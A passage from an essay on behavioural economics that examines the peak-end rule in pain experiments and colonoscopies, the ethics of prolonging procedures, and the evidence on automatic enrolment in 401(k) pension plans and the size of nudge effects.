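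Important experiences are harder to judge than cold water because they have wider effects. A pain scale doesn't measure a patient's fear, her embarrassment or her hope that the doctor will find nothing wrong. Her memory of the procedure may also affect whether she comes back. In the colonoscopy trial, 64 per cent of patients who ranked the procedure as the least unpleasant of eight experiences returned for another, compared with 45 per cent of those who ranked it the worst. If a second examination catches a cancer early, an extra minute of mild pain at the first hardly matters.

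Adding up experience over a longer period could include such consequences, but the period might have to cover the rest of the patient's life, and nobody has a moment-by-moment record of that. The simple sum is reliable only when an experience has little effect on the rest of a person's life.

This is one reason the 1997 article required a separate value judgement before anyone used experienced utility as the standard. The judgement is easy to make for the cold-water experiment, where the students had nothing at stake except how much their hands hurt. But that also makes the experiment a poor guide to decisions in which people have other aims. A woman who trains for a marathon, for example, also chooses more pain over less, and hardly anyone would call that a mistake.

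### What a doctor should do

Kahneman and colleagues pointed out that the cold-water experiment created a dilemma for doctors. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory. Yet patients who had tried both versions of a procedure would probably prefer to repeat the longer one. People usually give more weight to a choice based on experience than to one based on a description.

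Philosophers have disagreed about how serious the dilemma is. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treated it as a real moral problem for doctors, while Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argued that the experiments raise no serious ethical dilemma.

The strongest medical reason for prolonging a procedure is that patients may be more willing to have it again. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts this benefit but objects to doctors prolonging procedures secretly. Patients would probably want to know about extra pain that has no immediate medical purpose, and they cannot refuse it if they don't know about it. Doctors also cannot excuse the pain as an unintended side effect, because they would be prolonging the procedure in order to give patients a better memory of it. Telling patients might weaken the effect, and Armitage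 calls for research on whether it does.

But Armitage is too confident about the benefit. In the trial, the difference between return rates of 53 and 48 per cent could easily have been due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found. The effect was clearer among patients who were otherwise unlikely to return, of whom 43 per cent came back after the extended procedure and 32 per cent after the standard one. Even for them, a doctor could describe both endings and let the patient choose.

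### Choice as the only measure

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer denied that economics needs a measure of experience. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, first circulated in 2005, they argued that when economists call an option better for someone, they mean only that she would choose it. Psychologists and therapists may want to know what makes people happy, but Gul and Pesendorfer held that the answer cannot refute an economic theory that is not about happiness.

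This position is coherent, and it suits an economist who wants only to predict what people will do. If most people choose to repeat the long trial, he can predict that without asking whether it hurts more. But under this definition, the statement that people choose what is better for them is true whatever they choose, so it gives no reason to trust their choices. Anyone who offers it as a reason must mean something else by "better" and needs evidence other than the choice itself.

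The definition also leaves open which choice counts when a person's choices conflict. A student might take the towel after 60 seconds, then ask for the long trial seven minutes later. An economist who looked only at choices could not say which of the two was better for the student.

Kahneman and colleagues wanted to make it possible for evidence to contradict the claim that people maximise utility. They expected the claim to be roughly true in many situations and badly wrong in others. They did not conclude that someone else should decide for people. They thought the value of freedom and the danger of abuse of power were better reasons for letting people choose than the assumption that people always know what is good for them.

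### Kahneman's change of mind

In the late 1990s Kahneman proposed measuring a person's "objective happiness" by averaging her experienced utility over time. He later described the problem as a conflict between the experiencing self, which lives through each moment, and the remembering self, which looks back on the whole and makes the decisions.

Kahneman liked to tell the story of a man who said that a dreadful screech near the end of a symphony recording had ruined the experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only the memory, since the man had already enjoyed nearly all the music. This is true of the time before the screech, but the man's disappointment afterwards was also an experience, and it may have lasted longer than the symphony.

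By the time he wrote *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman no longer thought that experience alone could define well-being. One reason was a study of about 12,000 people who had entered elite American colleges in 1976 and said how important it was to them to become well off. Two decades later, those who had wanted a high income tended to be satisfied with their lives if they had earned one, and were much less satisfied if they had not. Kahneman concluded that a theory of well-being had to include people's goals as well as their feelings, but he offered no formula for weighing one against the other.

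He also asked people to imagine a holiday after which they would lose all their photographs and memories. Some said they would not bother to go. In a 2018 interview with the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, he said he had come to believe that people really want to be satisfied with their lives and with the story they can tell about them, rather than happy in the sense he had been measuring. He had similarly told Herfeld in 2014 that a reasonable decision should respect how one's future self will look back on it.

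But wanting something does not prove that it is good for the person who wants it, as Kahneman's experiments were meant to show. If he had accepted satisfaction as the standard merely because people pursue it, he would have come close to the position of the economists he was criticising. The difference is that researchers can measure satisfaction separately from choice, so they can still discover that someone has chosen badly. The 22 students probably chose badly by a standard that includes both feelings and goals, because the extra half-minute hurt and served no purpose that any of them mentioned.

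## Perceived and real interest: joining a pension plan

The students in the cold-water experiment had felt both trials before they chose between them, but a worker of 25 deciding how much to save for retirement has to guess what will be good for him at 70. Many workers never really decide and end up with the default, which is the option that applies if they do nothing. In 1998 an American company changed its default from not saving to saving, and the result became one of the best-known pieces of evidence in behavioural economics.

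### One firm, two rules

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health care and insurance company that offered its staff a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that American employees pay into before tax. Staff could contribute between 1 and 15 per cent of their pay and divide the money among nine funds. After their first year, the firm added 50 cents to each dollar they contributed, up to 6 per cent of pay.

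Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator to join. From then on, the firm enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. It put 3 per cent of their pay into a money market fund, a safe investment with low returns. They could change the rate or the fund at any time. The firm's own contributions and the choice of funds stayed the same.

Madrian and Shea compared these new employees with people who had joined the firm in the year before the change. The earlier group could also enter the plan from April 1998, but they still had to sign up. The table shows both groups after 3 to 15 months in the job.

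| | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Belonged to the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Pay group with the lowest participation | 13% | 80% |
| Pay group with the highest participation | 68% | 95% |
| Average contribution of those in the plan | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |

The gap of 49 percentage points may overstate the effect, because the earlier group had only three months to sign up. A year later, 49 per cent of that group had joined, which would make the gap about 37 points.

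Kahneman summarised the result as enrolment "close to 100 percent" when it was automatic and about half within the first year when workers had to sign up. The second figure is fair for people who had been at the firm a little longer, but the first should be 86 per cent. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from later research, shows participation reaching 100 per cent under automatic enrolment, but only after nearly three years. Among the workers in that chart who had to sign up, 80 per cent had joined by the twentieth month.

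Automatic enrolment also affected how people saved. Of the new employees, 61 per cent were contributing exactly 3 per cent to the money market fund, a combination that only 1 per cent of earlier employees had chosen. Some of them would have saved more under the old rule. If the change had only brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out, and all of them had kept the 3 per cent rate, 53 per cent of new employees would have been contributing at that rate, including the 4 per cent who would have picked it anyway. The actual share contributing 3 per cent was 65 per cent, so about 12 in every 100 new employees would probably have chosen a different rate, usually a higher one, under the old rule. That is a third of those who would have joined without prompting.

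The average contribution across all employees, including those outside the plan, rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 per cent of pay, a much smaller increase than one would expect from the jump in membership.

### Whether effort can explain it

Kahneman treated the effect of defaults as another violation of invariance, since the workers had the same options under both rules. Thaler calls such features of a choice "supposedly irrelevant factors", because the standard model predicts they will have no effect. Signing up does take some effort, but Kahneman thought that effort was "hardly sufficient to rationalize this behavior".

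Suppose a man earns $40,000 a year and has been at the firm for more than a year. If he contributes 6 per cent of his pay, he puts in $200 a month and the firm adds $100. Each month he delays joining costs him the firm's $100, and few people on that salary would pay that much every month to avoid an hour or two of paperwork.

He may need the $200 now, and there is a 10 per cent tax penalty for taking money out early. But Madrian and Shea point out that the firm's contribution can more than make up for the penalty. If he pays tax at 15 per cent, $100 of salary is worth $85 in cash. In the plan, the same $100 becomes $150. If he withdraws it all when he leaves the firm, and has stayed long enough to keep the firm's share, he still has $112.50 after the tax and the penalty.

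A new employee had less reason to hurry, because the firm contributed nothing in the first year. *Smaller than We Thought?* by Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) describes a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which waiting makes sense. Joining, leaving or changing the contribution costs a worker the equivalent of $250. He gains the right to keep his employer's contributions gradually over two years, and he cannot withdraw his savings while he has the job. Someone who may soon leave therefore gains little by signing up. If the firm has already enrolled a worker, he gains little by opting out. More people join as they become surer of keeping the employer's money.

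This model is a serious challenge to Kahneman because it reproduces the main pattern without assuming that workers are confused about what they want. But the $250 cost is part of the model and was not measured by observing people fill in forms. A cost of that size could include dislike of paperwork, fear of choosing the wrong fund or procrastination. The model also fits Madrian and Shea's firm less well after the first year. Employees there earned the right to the firm's contributions unusually early, yet about half were still not in the plan after 15 to 27 months.

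### Delay and advice

Madrian and Shea thought procrastination was the main reason so few people joined under the old rule. Employees had to choose a contribution rate and pick from nine funds, and psychologists have found that people put off complicated decisions. Participation in the earlier groups rose steadily the longer people stayed at the company. Under automatic enrolment, about 15 per cent opted out in the first month and hardly anyone left the plan after that. If many of the others had wanted to spend the money and were just putting off the phone call to opt out, participation should have fallen over the following year.

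This suggests that most employees were content to save, but it is weaker evidence that they would have chosen to. O'Donoghue and Rabin described procrastinators who believe every day that they will sort out their savings tomorrow, and some never do. Leaving the plan also takes some effort, so Choukhmane's model predicts that people will stay in it.

Employees gradually moved away from the default rate and fund. Among those in the plan, 92 per cent had both in the first month and 57 per cent after 15 months. This fits procrastination well, since we would expect people who need time to make a difficult decision to make it eventually.

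Other employees seem to have taken the default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea's best evidence for this comes from people who had joined the firm before April 1998 and had to pick a fund for themselves. Those who signed up after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had signed up before. Inertia cannot explain this, because the firm had not put these employees into any fund. They may have noticed that the firm was putting new staff into the money market fund and assumed it knew best. However, people who take longer to join may be more cautious investors. Madrian and Shea name both inertia and perceived advice as causes in the abstract of their 2001 article.

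The default also influenced people who had rejected part of it. Among automatically enrolled employees who had changed their contribution rate or fund, 30 per cent still had all their savings in the money market fund, compared with about 6 per cent of earlier employees. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to advice and partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point.

Whether the workers made a mistake depends on which explanation is right. If deciding really costs someone $250, he may be right to do nothing. A person who follows what looks like expert advice is also behaving sensibly, though in this case a cautious employer had not meant to give any. Only the procrastinator fails to do what he intends to do.

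Choukhmane found that workers whom one employer had enrolled automatically were less likely to save in their next job if they had to sign up there. Pure inattention would not produce this pattern. The workers may have felt that they had already saved enough, which would mean they were paying some attention to their savings. But they may also have got used to an employer arranging everything.

### Which choice to believe

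If the two groups at the firm Madrian and Shea studied were alike, between 37 and 49 of every 100 employees would save under one rule and not under the other. An economist who infers preferences from choices would have to conclude that these people prefer both saving to spending and spending to saving. Experienced utility, the standard from the cold-water experiment, is little help in judging a decision that affects a whole lifetime.

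Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed another standard, by which a person chooses badly if he would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. Someone who intends to join the plan but never gets round to it has chosen badly by this standard. Someone who stays out to pay off a credit card at 20 per cent interest probably hasn't, and automatic enrolment could leave him worse off if he doesn't notice the deduction.

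Thaler and Sunstein called their approach libertarian paternalism. An employer who enrols his staff automatically is a paternalist because he is trying to make them better off, and a libertarian because they can easily refuse. Automatic enrolment is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that forbids none of them and hardly alters their costs. Thaler and Sunstein argued that an employer cannot avoid influencing his staff to some extent, since some default must apply to those who never return the form.

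Kahneman and Thaler warned in a joint article that people's mistakes do not give anyone else the right to choose for them. Whoever chooses can make mistakes too. The firm in Madrian and Shea's study picked a contribution rate and a fund that almost none of its employees had wanted, and many of its most willing savers ended up with less in their accounts as a result.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make a more basic objection. Economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes often try to work out what the person would have preferred if he had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, so that removing inattention and weak will would leave a consistent set of preferences. They see no psychological reason to believe that it would.

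A 30-year-old woman with perfect attention, information and self-control would know exactly what $200 a month would buy her now and what it would be worth to her at 70. She would still think about her rent if her employer asked whether she wanted to give up $200 of her salary, and about her old age if he asked whether she wanted to give up her pension. Both concerns are real, and neither rests on an error of fact or logic. Thinking harder would not necessarily tell her which should count for more.

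Another critique, *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, presents the problem as a clash between two principles. The first is that what is good for a person does not depend on the context in which she chooses. The second, consumer sovereignty, gives authority to her own choices. The two principles conflict when a worker saves only if saving is the default. If her choices determine what is good for her, then saving is good for her under one default and bad for her under the other. If the default makes no difference to what is good for her, then at least one of her choices was wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

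Defenders of the approach have replied that they do not need to assume an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An adviser can look for a coherent set of preferences that fits what the woman cares about, without claiming that it was already in her mind. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but more than one coherent set may fit. She might reasonably save 3 or 10 per cent, depending on how much weight she gives to her old age.

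The objection therefore has less force against automatic enrolment itself than against any particular contribution rate. Most employees who were enrolled stayed in the plan, and many who were not eventually joined, so most would probably choose to save something. Their behaviour is a much poorer guide to how much they should save, since employees who chose for themselves picked rates from 1 to 15 per cent. An employer who doubts that he can discover people's true preferences could instead make the decision easier, for example by offering a menu of popular options, as Madrian and Shea suggested.

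### What happens to the savings

Automatic enrolment can serve a worker's interest in having a pension only if the money is still there when he retires. Madrian and Shea, who had doubts about this from the start, simulated 20 years in which nobody changed his rate or fund. By the fourth year, average balances under automatic enrolment had fallen behind those under the old rule, because 3 per cent of pay in a money market fund grows slowly. Among people with small balances, at the 25th percentile, automatic enrolment stayed ahead for 18 years. Madrian and Shea called this a worst case, since some employees had already moved away from the default. The 2001 article mentions the simulation only briefly, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011).

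They proposed that employers start with a low contribution rate and raise it automatically in small steps. Many employers now do this, usually raising the rate by 1 per cent of pay each year, and employees can opt out of the increases. Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both. They compared 62,430 people who joined these firms in the year after the change with 55,937 who had joined in the year before.

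To measure the long-run effect, they calculated the constant contribution that would have left each employee with the same savings at the end of the job. They assumed that people who changed jobs would behave the same way in the next one. Each row of the table includes one more factor than the row above.

| Extra saving, as a share of pay | Automatic enrolment (4 firms) | Automatic increases added later (2 firms) | Both at once (3 firms) |
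|---|---|---|---|
| Projected from the first year | 2.20% | 0.82% | 3.12% |
| Using five years of behaviour | 1.84% | 0.66% | 2.41% |
| After losing some employer contributions | 1.48% | 0.60% | 1.84% |
| After withdrawals | 0.62% | 0.23% | 0.81% |

For someone earning $40,000, the effect of automatic enrolment shrinks from $880 a year to about $250, partly because employees who had to sign up caught up over time with those enrolled automatically. Automatic increases were also less popular than in an earlier study, which had put acceptance at about 85 per cent. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase and 29 per cent the third. Many people also changed jobs before they had earned the right to all of their employer's contributions.

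The largest reduction came from withdrawals. On average, people cashed out 42 per cent of their savings when they left a firm. They did not choose all of these withdrawals, so the figure does not prove that they never really wanted to save. If an account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it without asking and send the former employee a cheque. Automatic enrolment had created many such accounts, and cashing them out by default partly reversed its effect on saving.

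Even a deliberate withdrawal is hard to interpret. Choi, Laibson and two other economists have described a model in which the same excessive preference for the present makes people put off opting out, so that they save, and later makes them spend the money as soon as they can reach it. If the model is right, the withdrawal shows their real interest no better than the enrolment did. But someone who has just lost his job may have good reason to want cash more than a pension.

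Another worry is that people borrow to replace the money going into their pensions. In a large study that Choi and colleagues cite, extra unsecured debt offset about 20 per cent of the savings that automatic enrolment had created. But the enrolled workers were less likely to get into financial distress, so the debt does not seem to have harmed them much.

Choi and colleagues did not try to calculate whether the extra saving made people better off. They suggest that American policymakers who want larger effects could make retirement savings harder to withdraw or require people to save more. Such policies would probably work better than defaults, but they restrict the freedom of choice that libertarian paternalism is meant to preserve. A worker with unusual needs can opt out of a default but not a legal requirement to save, so supporters of compulsion need much stronger grounds for thinking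 that they know his real interest.

### Publication bias

*The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a blog post about these results, quotes an email that called automatic saving "the crown jewel of the Nudge literature". The Edlin factor is a rule of thumb for scaling down published findings, which tend to be exaggerated. It doesn't quite fit this case, because Choi and colleagues also found large effects in the first year. The early studies measured those effects correctly but didn't follow people for long enough.

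Exaggerated results are a more serious problem for nudges in general. Suppose a reminder letter has no effect and 40 teams test it. A few will find an improvement by chance, and if journals publish only those few, anyone who averages the published results will conclude that the letter works. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and her colleagues combined more than 400 results on various nudges and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, although they noticed signs of this bias. Maximilian Maier and his colleagues then applied a stronger correction to the same data, and the estimate fell to about 0.04, close to zero. Maier's team allowed that some nudges might still work.

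The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the guesswork by obtaining the results of trials run by government nudge units, including unpublished ones. According to Choi and colleagues, the effects in these trials were smaller than in academic studies, and publication bias explained 60 to 70 per cent of the difference.

DellaVigna and Linos left out nudges that changed a default, so their result doesn't show how well automatic enrolment works. An average over letters, labels and defaults is little help either, because people have to act on a letter, while a default works when they do nothing. A 2019 meta-analysis of defaults found a large average effect. That average could be too high for the same reason as the others, but payroll records for tens of thousands of employees also show clearly that defaults change who joins a pension plan.

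Those records have a milder form of the same problem. Choi and colleagues found some of their firms by looking for sudden jumps in the number of employees contributing at a particular rate. They acknowledge that this method could have missed policies that had little effect, in which case even their modest estimates may be too high.
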